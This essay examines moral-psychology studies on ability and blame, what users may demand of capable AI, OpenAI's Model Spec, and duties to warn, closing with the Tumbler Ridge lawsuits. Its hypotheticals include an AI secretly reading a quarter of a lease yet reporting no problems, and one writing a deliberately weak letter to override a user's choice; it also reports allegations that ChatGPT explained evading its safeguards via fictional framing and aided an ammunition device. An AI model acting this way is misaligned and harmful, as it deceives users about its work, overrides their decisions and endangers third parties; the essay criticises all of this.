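Arguments about duty often rest on what most people would say about a case, such as that they would excuse the weak swimmer on the beach. Psychologists and philosophers have tested such judgements by giving volunteers short stories and asking who ought to have acted or who is to blame. The answers can show how common an intuition is and whether it depends on something irrelevant, such as a question's word order, but they cannot settle what anyone owes, because the majority can be wrong.

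### Duties nobody can carry out

Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, ran eight experiments on whether ordinary Americans accept that "ought implies can". In one story, Walter promises to pick up Brown at the airport but has a serious car accident that day. Of the roughly 40 people who read it, 80% chose the answer that Walter was obligated to pick up Brown but physically unable to. In another, a lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, and 93% of 41 participants said she had a duty to rescue both but could not. Very few blamed her, with an average rating of 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 7. Buckwalter and Turri concluded that people ordinarily reject "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can".

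Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that the wording had produced this result. "Obligated but unable" fairly summarizes Walter's story, in which he first acquires a duty and then cannot carry it out. They gave the story to 123 people. With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated but unable". When the answers used "even if" and "because" instead of "but" and "and", only 5% said Walter was obligated even if he was unable. Reversing only the order of the two halves of each answer brought the figure to 47.5%.

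Kurthy and colleagues also asked people what they had meant. Of the 31 who had chosen "obligated but unable", 23 said they did not mean that Walter still had the duty after the accident. With a clearer question, 126 of 127 people said he no longer had it, and 79% of 42 people said the lifeguard did not have to rescue both swimmers. Most of those who still thought the lifeguard had a duty said that she should at least try, which she could do. Kurthy and colleagues seem right about Walter, since the participants explained their own answers.

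In another experiment, participants read that Adams had promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away, but at 11.45 could no longer get there in time. When his car had broken down, 68% of participants denied that he still ought to meet Brown at noon. When he had stayed at home because he no longer wanted to go, 60% said he still ought to. Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, concluded that such judgements depend on blame, not ability. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, added that the meaning of "ought" therefore does not include "can" in the way that the meaning of "bachelor" includes "male".

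The 60% is some evidence for this, but when people say that Adams ought to be at lunch, they may be complaining that he stayed at home. Miller's rescuer who handcuffs himself to a tree deserves the same complaint, whether or not he still has a duty to swim. In the Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant’s ‘ought implies can’ principle* (2016), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the researchers, accepts that many people find such duties unfair, but says "I think that's the way morality is". He may be right, but he needs a moral argument as well as a survey to show it.

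None of these experiments compares an able person with a more able one, so they provide little evidence about whether extra ability adds to a duty.

### Wealth and generosity

People broadly agree that the rich should give more, but they disagree about how much a given income allows someone to spare. In *Passing the buck to the wealthier*, Berman, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020) asked 505 people online how much they should give to charity if their household earned $50,000 a year. The less people actually earned, the more they thought they should give at that income. A line fitted to their answers puts the amount at about $375 for someone earning $20,000 and about $210 for someone earning $50,000. Poorer participants also thought, more than richer participants did, that a household on $50,000 could easily make a one-off payment of $2,000. The same pattern appeared when another 1,002 people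 judged someone else of their own age, sex and family situation.

Berman and colleagues conclude that people at every income level they studied "pass the buck" to higher earners, who in turn pass it to people who earn still more. Income explained only about 6% of the variation in the amounts in the first experiment, so many individuals did not fit the pattern.

The study also does not establish whose answer is right. A poorer person may overlook some of a higher earner's expenses, while the higher earner may have got used to luxuries and now regard them as needs. If Lichtenberg is right that people's needs depend partly on what their neighbours have, both may be partly right. But what a household on $50,000 owes can hardly depend on the income of the person judging it, so neither answer is a reliable measure of duty. Berman and colleagues asked only about households, but nearly everyone who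 judges a large AI company has far less money than it does, and may likewise overlook some of its expenses and overestimate what it can spare.

### Skill, knowledge and blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) propose that people judge an unintended harm in steps. They ask whether someone caused it, then whether that person was supposed to prevent it, and then whether the person had the knowledge and ability to do so. If this is right, greater ability should increase blame mainly for people who already had a duty to prevent the harm. It would add little to the blame for a seabed-mapping machine that nobody expected to rescue anyone.

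In *Blame the Skilled*, Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado used a darts game to test how skill affects blame and credit. Fifty-two participants judged 27 pairs of players, and a pair won if either player hit the centre. During practice, the skilled players had hit it with 15 darts out of 20 and the unskilled players with 6. When a pair lost, participants blamed skilled players more, giving them an average of 6.4 out of 10, compared with 5.7 for unskilled players. When a pair won, participants gave both kinds of player about 6.1 for credit.

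This modestly supports the view that people judge a lifeguard's bad throw more strictly than a weak swimmer's. The difference was less than one point, and although 29 participants blamed skilled players more on average, 19 blamed them less. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine a skilled player hitting the centre, so her miss seems more avoidable. But a player who hits the centre 75% of the time will miss with a quarter of her darts even if she always tries her best. Like Vincent's surgeon, she can fail without doing anything wrong.

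Effort may be a better reason for blame than ability, because people control their effort more directly. Gerstenberg and colleagues describe a 1970 experiment by Bernard Weiner and Andy Kukla in which participants rewarded or punished imaginary students for their exam results. Participants punished students more for failing if they had high ability, but effort made a bigger difference than ability.

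What people know also affects how others judge them. In an experiment that Gilbert describes for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Josh lends his car to Sarah, who has a serious accident. Participants thought Josh had done more to cause the accident if he knew that his brakes were faulty. If he had also warned Sarah, their ratings fell almost to the level for when he didn't know about the fault. People therefore seem to object more to a failure to use knowledge than to the knowledge itself, which fits the superior knowledge rule in negligence law.

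### Robots and automated cars

Malle also worked on *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), an early comparison of blame for people and robots. In two online experiments, a total of 316 participants considered a runaway mine train that is about to kill four miners. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Participants expected the robot to divert the train more than they expected the man to, and they blamed the robot more for not doing so. They blamed the man more for diverting the train than for doing nothing.

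The man and the robot could both throw the switch, so greater capability does not explain the difference in how participants judged them. Perhaps participants excused the man for being reluctant to kill someone and assumed that a robot would feel no such reluctance. That would fit the idea that an agent with nothing to give up has fewer excuses. It would also mean that participants disagree with Grau, who thinks robots should not sacrifice people for others. Either way, people's reactions to an invented emergency are weak evidence about what a real robot should do.

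People sometimes judge machines less harshly than humans. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants about cars that killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worried that this would make juries too lenient about faulty cars. This seems a real danger, because a manufacturer can often correct a fault in every car it has sold, while blaming one driver may improve only that driver.

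### Whether people expect a smarter AI to be more moral

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with about 3,900 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 695 participants read about either a man or an imaginary AI system. Some of them learned only that experts had found the man or the AI extremely intelligent, or very unintelligent. They expected the intelligent man to be more moral than the unintelligent one, and thought the same about the AI.

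A more intelligent agent might well be better at understanding what hurts people, which is part of being moral. Myers and Everett therefore distinguished moral competence, such as knowing why people condemn an act, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help others. They told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were. In a study of 362 people, participants considered a scenario in which a scientific breakthrough made a human, Tom, or an AI, OmegaAI, far more intelligent. On a seven-point scale, ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Participants also trusted OmegaAI more than before, but their trust in Tom hardly changed.

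This inference from intelligence to good motives is risky. According to the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong have defended, a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goals. To adapt Armstrong's example, making a chess computer better at chess will not make it start feeding the hungry. More capable AI models tend to match people's moral judgements better, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Participants may therefore be roughly right about current models for the wrong reason, and they could be badly wrong about a capable model if someone had removed its safety training.

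The effect also depends on how intelligent the AI is at the start. In a study of 739 people, OmegaAI began with very low intelligence, and the breakthrough raised its overall morality rating by about 1.1 points. In a pilot study, OmegaAI began at about the level of ChatGPT, and becoming "super intelligent" raised its average morality rating only from 3.22 to 3.46, according to the supplement by Myers and Everett. The smaller increase is probably a better guide to how people would react to a new model from an AI company, though participants in both studies rated a description, not a system they had used.

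In a pilot study, 331 participants read either that AI would soon surpass human intelligence or that it would never come close. Those who read that it would surpass human intelligence expected AI to be more moral and trustworthy, but also more dangerous, than the other group did. They still expected it to be less moral than the average human.

These ratings are all predictions about what an AI would be like. Someone can expect a clever AI system to be helpful, as she might expect a friendly neighbour to be, without thinking that it has a duty to help her.

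### How much safer than a human driver

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu and colleagues asked 499 people how much road risk they would accept from human drivers and from self-driving cars. They estimated that people would tolerate self-driving cars only if the cars were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Diamantis's combined-average standard for AI negligence would require much less safety.

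Unfamiliarity may explain part of this demand. Few people had ridden in a self-driving car in 2019, and people often fear a new danger more than a familiar one that kills more often. If so, the margin they demand should shrink as the cars become familiar, and the 2019 figure may already be out of date. But people's views of a technology may not depend much on how well they think they understand it. In two of the pilot studies by Myers and Everett, people who said they knew more about AI did not expect it to be significantly more or less moral than others did.

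Distrust of companies could have a similar effect, and it is not always a mistake. Suppose a customer suspects that a company's self-driving cars crash three times as often as it admits. The published accident rate would have to be a third of the human rate before she believed the cars were as safe as human drivers. Independent checks on the company's figures would address her worry better than a lower published rate. Researchers cannot easily separate this distrust from dislike of the machine itself if they ask people only what accident rate they would accept.

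Azim Shariff and colleagues blame two other biases in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2021), which reports three studies with 4,566 participants. One is an aversion to algorithms. The other is that people tend to think they drive better than average, so a car slightly safer than the average driver seems more dangerous to them than driving themselves.

Most drivers can be right to believe they are safer than average, because a few bad drivers can raise the average accident rate a lot. Suppose 90 out of 100 drivers have 1 accident per million miles, the other 10 have 11, and they all drive the same distance. The average is 2, so 90% of them are safer than average. A self-driving car with 1.5 accidents per million miles would prevent a quarter of all accidents if everyone used it, but would increase the risk for each of the 90 good drivers.

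Those drivers have a good reason not to switch if they are right about which group they are in, but that is no reason to keep others from using the car. If the 10 bad drivers used it, their accident rate would fall from 11 per million miles to 1.5, and everyone else on the road would be safer too.

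## What users may demand of a highly capable AI

A driver deciding whether to trust a self-driving car can look up its accident rate. Someone who asks an AI system whether a new medicine is safe with her blood pressure pills usually has no such figure, and she is asking because she cannot check the answer herself.

### Dependence and the gap in knowledge

A user who will act on an AI's answer but cannot tell whether it is good is in much the same position as a railway passenger who could not inspect the boiler. On Goodin's view, this vulnerability gives whoever provides the system a special responsibility towards her. A user's claims are much weaker when she can judge the result and loses little if it is bad, as with a birthday poem.

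Because a user will act on the answer, she can demand competent work. That means reasonable care, not a correct answer every time, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on what she tells the system. But if she asks about a medicine and forgets to mention her other pills, a system that knows how often drugs interact should ask what else she takes.

A patient who cannot check the system's answer can also demand that it be candid about its uncertainty. Suppose a system answers 98% of questions about common drugs correctly but only 70% of those about rare ones, and nine questions in ten concern common drugs. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%. A patient asking about a rare drug would trust the answer far too much if she knew only the overall figure, so the system should tell her how reliable it is on her kind of question. If it later finds a mistake in its answer, it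 should tell her without being asked. But, as with false alarms, too many warnings would lead her to ignore them.

A user also cannot see whose interests the advice serves, so she can demand loyalty. That loyalty does not extend to wronging other people, so the system may help her argue with her doctor but may not help her forge a prescription. The ban on manipulation has hardly any exceptions. A smoker may ask the system to nag her whenever she mentions cigarettes, but then she knows what it is doing and can tell it to stop.

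A user can claim the right to make her own choices even when a system knows far more than she does about drugs, because it may not know better what she should care about. This claim covers decisions about her own life and is weaker for children. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) accordingly introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17.

### A singer's letter to his surgeon

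Loyalty and respect for choice conflict when a user seems to be choosing badly. Suppose Daniel, a professional singer aged 60, has early throat cancer. With surgery, 90 out of 100 patients like him are alive after five years, but he would never sing again. With radiotherapy, 80 are alive and most keep their voices. He tells an AI system that he has chosen radiotherapy and asks for help with a letter to his surgeon. He adds that if the cancer comes back, he can have the operation then at no extra risk.

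Suppose the last point is false, because operating after radiotherapy is riskier. The system should correct it before writing anything, since Daniel may be relying on it. It should also make sure that he knows the survival figures, and its wording could influence his choice. It could truthfully say that radiotherapy lowers his chance of survival from 90% to 80%, or that radiotherapy doubles his chance of dying from 10% to 20%. If the system chose the second wording to frighten him into surgery, it would be manipulating him, even though the numbers are accurate. It would be fairer to say that for every 100 patients who choose radiotherapy instead of surgery, ten more die within five years.

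Daniel replies that he understands and would still rather take the risk than stop singing. The system has evidence that most singers who lose their voices adapt better than they expected, and it predicts that he would be happier after surgery. It should tell him this, because he could hardly know it himself, and perhaps suggest that he talk to singers who have had each treatment. If he still wants radiotherapy, it should write the best letter it can. If it wrote a deliberately weak letter, or reminded him a fourth time about the ten deaths, it would be replacing his judgement with its own. Even if its prediction is correct, that may not settle the matter, because singing may matter to Daniel for more than the happiness it brings.

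The case changes if Daniel says that he has not slept for a week and doesn't much care whether he lives. His choice may then come from despair, and the system has good reason to urge him to speak to a doctor before he sends the letter. But a system that dislikes a decision can nearly always find some sign of distress in the person making it. One safeguard is to ask whether the system would also have slowed him down if he had chosen surgery in the same state of mind. If not, it is probably objecting to the choice and using his distress as an excuse.

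### London and Heidari's account of assistance

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) formally distinguish helping people from merely managing them. They set out two necessary conditions for a morally permissible interaction with an AI system, and two sufficient conditions for one that provides meaningful benefit. Their ideal is a system that helps people advance their own life plans and well-being while upholding their basic rights.

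The account builds on Sen's work on capability as a measure of how well off people are. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as singing or having safe shelter. London and Heidari write a person's functionings as

b = f(x; s, c)

where x stands for the person's resources, s for the conditions of the society around them, c for personal characteristics, and f for the way they use the resources. For example, strong legs help to turn a two-storey house into safe shelter, and the same house may stop being safe as its owner grows weaker. A person's freedom, Q, is the set of all the combinations of functionings they could reach by choosing different resources or using them differently.

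Information counts as a resource. If Daniel's system never mentioned radiotherapy and he had no other way to learn of it, Q would no longer include any future in which he keeps singing, even if surgery gave him more years on average. This is one reason not to score his well-being with a single number. London and Heidari object that such scores assume people can trade any part of life against any other. They think people have a claim to a basic minimum in each of several areas of life, so a care robot that locked an old man in his room could not make up for it with better meals.

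Real assistance must meet the minimum and also help with projects the person has reason to value. London and Heidari distinguish several ways an interaction can fall short: unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. Users are perhaps least likely to notice domination, which political philosophers often define as living under someone's unchecked power, even if that person never uses it. A user whose assistant gives excellent advice is still exposed to domination if the company could change the advice without telling her.

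The main practical difficulty is finding out what someone's life plan is. A system must either collect a lot of private information or guess, and people often ask for advice because they haven't worked out what they want. The model works better as a list of questions for designers than as an automatic test. Without those questions, designers might count any task the system completes as a benefit. London and Heidari do not intend developers to automate the model, and they expect both ethical and technical problems if anyone tries.

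### Assistants as fiduciaries

Some lawyers think the companies behind these systems should owe users a fiduciary's duty of loyalty. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that online companies that hold people's personal data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers, because users have to trust these companies and cannot watch what they do. The argument seems stronger for AI assistants, which also give advice and act for people.

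Suppose an AI assistant finds two equally good flights, one for £400 and one for £460. The airline selling the more expensive one pays the assistant's maker a £30 commission. If the assistant books that flight, the user pays £60 more so that the maker can earn £30, and she will probably never find out. A fiduciary would have to book the cheaper flight or at least get her informed consent to the other one. The duty would have to fall on the maker, since an assistant has no profits to hand back.

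In 2019 Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. The law could answer this by ranking the duties. A doctor at a for-profit hospital, for example, must still put her patients ahead of the owners. This answer is less convincing for a company that earns most of its money from advertising, because its customers pay it to influence users. A strict duty of loyalty might require the company to find another business model, which may be a reason for or against the duty.

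Another problem is that one system serves people on opposite sides. A landlord and a tenant may both ask it to negotiate the same rent, and a lawyer could not normally act for both. Keeping the two conversations separate would protect each side's secrets, but both users would still get the same slanted advice if the developer had trained the system to prefer quick settlements. Full fiduciary duties therefore seem most suitable for assistants that handle someone's money, health or legal affairs, where slanted advice does serious damage. They would be excessive for a chatbot that suggests recipes.

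### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the latest version on 29 October 2026, which organises its guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes doing work people can rely on.

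These values cover most of what a user could reasonably demand, but the Spec does not promise her undivided loyalty. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers (here, the businesses that build products on its models) direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. OpenAI (2025) set out the ranking in more detail in the previous edition:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override. Most are prohibitions, for example on contributing to catastrophic risks.
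2. System rules, which only OpenAI can set or change, for example to suit a user's age.
3. Developers' instructions.
4. Users' instructions.
5. Guidelines, which give way even to hints in the conversation about what the user wants.

The new edition revises this chain of command and adds advice on using context to work out what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

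Suppose an insurer builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model and instructs it to discuss only the insurer's own policies. A customer asks whether a rival would be cheaper. Under the ranking, the insurer's instruction comes first, and the customer may not know about it. OpenAI justified giving developers wide latitude partly because it expected those who restrict users too much to lose out in an open market. But competition can have that effect only if customers know about the restrictions. The chatbot should therefore at least tell her that it cannot compare other companies' policies, so that she can look elsewhere.

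The 2025 edition also listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. This is a normal aim for a company, but a trustee could not add it to the purposes of a trust.

The 2025 rule on lying was fairly strict. It covered saying false things and deliberately withholding information that would change the user's understanding. But it was a default that a developer could override, for instance to let a model play a character in a game. A character who lies in a game wrongs nobody, but the same freedom would be hard to defend in an application that gives medical advice.

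Another rule in that edition required models to try to prevent imminent real-world harm, for example when there was an urgent safety hazard or a clear sign that someone was about to hurt themselves. In most cases, the model was only supposed to point out the danger, give general safety advice and suggest where to find help. A message from Daniel saying that he planned to kill himself that night would trigger this rule, but his decision to have radiotherapy would not, since the danger is years away and he understands it.

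The hard part of Daniel's case comes earlier, when caring for him and respecting his choice call for different actions. Ranking instructions does not help there, because nobody else has given an instruction that conflicts with his. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples added in the new edition have overdetermined answers and do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

OpenAI's models do not yet fully follow the Spec. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), the company admitted this in 2025 and again in October 2026, when it said it was exploring new training methods. By then, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) had presented a set of tests to measure how well models follow the Spec.

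### Whether users may demand the system's full ability

A user's claims on an AI system come from depending on its help, and they do not give her a right to every kind of help. She may still feel cheated when it refuses to do something she knows it can do. If a novelist asks for the exact dose of a poison that would escape a post-mortem, the system may refuse because other people could use the answer to poison someone. It owes her a clear refusal, so that she can change the plot or ask a toxicologist.

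Secretly doing worse work is a more serious wrong. Suppose a tenant asks a system to check a 40-page lease, and it reads only ten pages to save computing power and reports no problems. She will sign believing it read the whole lease. An open refusal would have been much better for her, since she would have known to ask someone else. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is holding back, though it need not always give its reasons. Withholding them is sometimes sensible, for example when explaining a refusal would show an attacker what to ask next.

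Unequal access is harder to judge. Companies commonly charge more for stronger models, and a user who has paid for a basic service has no grounds for complaint just because someone else has a better one. But users of a weaker model should know that it is weaker, and some questions are too dangerous to leave to a weaker model.

Suppose a strong model costs 50 cents per question about drug doses and gets 1% wrong, while a weak one costs one cent and gets 4% wrong. For a million questions, the strong model costs $490,000 more and makes 30,000 fewer mistakes, or about $16 per mistake avoided. If even a small share of those mistakes would injure someone, Hand's formula supports using the strong model for all dose questions, including those from people who pay nothing. The company could still use the weak model for those users' low-stakes requests, such as birthday poems. OpenAI accepted part of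 this in 2025, when it committed to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in ChatGPT.

### Enforcement and the state lawsuits

A user would find most of these demands hard to enforce. The Spec describes what OpenAI wants from its models and is not, by itself, a contract with her. A court might treat it as evidence of what reasonable care required, as courts do with industry standards, but she would first have to discover that something had gone wrong. That is difficult when she cannot see the developer's instructions and, under the 2025 edition, sees at most a summary of the model's private reasoning. She can switch to another company, but that helps little if she has already acted on bad advice.

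State attorneys general can gather complaints from many users and demand documents that no single user could get. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) began the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on 1 June. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main accusation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children.

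Eight U.S. states suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI made some models flattering and humanlike to keep people using them, which closely matches the user's complaint about manipulation, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. The states want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, along with civil penalties and damages (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

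In a statement reproduced in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It also said that no system can be perfect, that it would keep adding safeguards, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answer that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

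Texas then sued on 23 October (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*), and California sued in November, mainly over harm to a third party. No court appears to have decided by early December 2026 whether any of the states' allegations are true. In the only ruling, which was procedural, a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*).

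The suits could change the product even without a verdict. In August, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. But a case about misleading safety claims depends on what the company told the public. A company that promised nothing would be harder to sue on those grounds, though its users might rely on it just as much. To protect them, a court would have to hold the company to a standard of care regardless of its advertising, as negligence law already does for doctors and truck drivers.

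## Duties to warn, report and rescue

People attacked by a ChatGPT user may have no connection with OpenAI, unlike a user who gets bad advice from the chatbot. They often complain that the company could have protected them and did nothing. Such complaints generally fare poorly under common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and most of Canada.

### The bystander in common law

Common law imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger. If an Olympic swimmer on the beach watches a bather drown, his family cannot sue her, even if she could easily have reached him. Her skill makes no difference, because the superior knowledge rule only affects how careful people must be when they already owe someone a duty of care.

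This can produce ugly results. In Osterlind v. Hill (1928), a Massachusetts case, Hill rented a canoe to a drunk man. The canoe capsized, and the man clung to it for about half an hour, shouting for help, before he drowned. His estate said Hill had heard the shouts and ignored them. The court held that Hill was not liable even if this was true.

Defenders of the rule that there is no general duty to rescue argue that a ban on harming people leaves everyone free to do almost anything else, while a duty to rescue could interrupt anyone's plans at any time. They also argue that if a hundred people watched and did nothing, a court would struggle to decide which of them to blame. Neither argument is persuasive when only one person hears a drowning swimmer's shouts and that person has a boat.

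Courts and legislatures have made several exceptions:

- Some relationships create a duty to protect, such as those between parents and children, schools and pupils, or carriers and passengers.
- Anyone who puts another person in danger, in many places even innocently, must take reasonable steps to help.
- Anyone who starts a rescue must carry it out with reasonable care and must not leave the victim worse off, for example by sending other helpers away.
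- A few statutes require help. Vermont, for instance, can fine people up to $100 for failing to give reasonable assistance to someone in grave danger.

A California appeal court came close to adding another exception in Soldano v. O'Daniels (1983). A man ran from a saloon, where someone was threatening a customer, to a bar across the road. He asked the bartender to call the police or let him do it. The bartender refused, and the customer was shot dead. The court thought the bartender did not have to make the call himself, but that his employer could be liable because the bartender had stopped the man from making it.

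Under these rules, the company that owns the seabed-mapping machine would probably owe the twelve bathers nothing. That could change if the company had told the council that its floats would watch the beach, and the council had dismissed the lifeguard as a result. The company would then have taken on the task, and people would be depending on it.

### France and Germany

French and German criminal law both punish people who fail to help someone in danger. In France, anyone who deliberately withholds help they could have given without risk to themselves or others faces up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine. People can meet this duty by helping in person or by calling for help, so someone who swims too poorly to rescue a drowning person must still call for help if they have a phone.

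The German offence carries at most one year in prison. It covers accidents, emergencies and dangers to the public. Bystanders need to give only help that is necessary and reasonable to expect of them, and do not have to put themselves in considerable danger or neglect other important duties. German courts therefore have more room to weigh burdens, much as Collins does in her conditions for a duty to assist. In both countries, the swimmer who lies on her towel commits a crime, and her ability matters because it determines what she could safely have done.

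Both offences require the bystander to know about the danger, so if a machine detects eleven bathers but alerts no human, there may be nobody to prosecute.

Germany also makes it a crime not to report credible information about certain planned offences, including murder, if the information arrives while there is still time to prevent them. Common law has no equally broad duty. Even under the German rule, a company that reads violent messages would find it hard to judge whether they describe a plan or a fantasy.

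### Tarasoff

The leading American case on warning strangers began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

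In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the California Supreme Court allowed Tatiana Tarasoff's parents to sue the therapists of the man who killed her. It held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the intended victim or telling the police. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins", meaning that confidentiality does not extend to cases where disclosure is needed to protect others.

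The duty rested on the special relationship between therapist and patient. The campus police had also met Poddar and had more power to stop him, but the court found that they owed Tarasoff no duty because they had no such relationship with her or Poddar. The ability to prevent the killing was clearly not enough to create a duty.

A later case made it equally important that the victim be identifiable. In Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), a county released a boy who had said he would kill some young child in the neighbourhood, and within a day he killed a neighbour's son. The same court found no duty to warn, partly because a general warning to every parent would have done little good. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

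Justice Clark, dissenting in Tarasoff, feared that patients who expected their therapists to report them would say less or avoid therapy, and that more violence would follow. His objection applies to chatbots too, perhaps more strongly, since a user can switch to another one in a minute.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She had described scenarios involving gun violence. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports that lawsuits against the company allege that a safety team read the messages and recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders overruled it. OpenAI closed the account and did not contact the police. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* reports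 that the company made no referral because the messages fell below its threshold. Van Rootselaar opened a second account.

On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. That spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police (*CP24's U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

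Victims and families filed seven lawsuits in April and 30 more on 2 September. The new plaintiffs included teachers and students who had survived the attack, which wounded 27 people (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). British Columbia's government sued on 21 September, also alleging that OpenAI's leaders had rejected their staff's advice (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

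OpenAI first responded in September with dozens of motions arguing that British Columbia's courts should hear the cases, because the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental health care, gun laws and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In a later motion, whose text became public on 7 December, OpenAI denies having the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the shooter's chats selectively. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

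As of 8 December, no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all of the chat logs sealed and allowed only narrow redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons. She noted that neither the Canadian police nor the province had asked for secrecy.

### Whether OpenAI had a duty

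OpenAI is right that it is not a therapist. It did not examine Van Rootselaar or agree to treat her, and it has far too many users to know them as a therapist knows a patient. But users confide in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had enough control to read her messages and close her account. A court could reasonably treat that as a different kind of special relationship, although that would extend Tarasoff considerably.

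The requirement of an identifiable victim may be a bigger obstacle. If the user never indicated whom she meant to attack, the Thompson case favours OpenAI. But that requirement makes most sense when the only useful step is to warn the victim. The police can visit someone who has threatened nobody in particular, and they might find her guns.

Canadian courts might decide these cases differently. In Smith v. Jones (1999), Canada's Supreme Court let a psychiatrist reveal a man's plan to kill prostitutes in one part of Vancouver, though the man had not named a specific victim. However, the court was considering when professionals are allowed to disclose a danger, and it did not decide when they are required to.

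The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding the shooter, a claim that does not depend on a duty to rescue. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and had advised her on improving a 3D-printed ammunition device, which it called "super cute". If that is true, OpenAI looks more like someone who helped to create the danger than like the swimmer on her towel. The 1,800 refusals are some evidence of care, but they do not excuse the answers that ChatGPT should have refused. If many of the refusals concerned violence, they also suggest that the company had plenty of warning.

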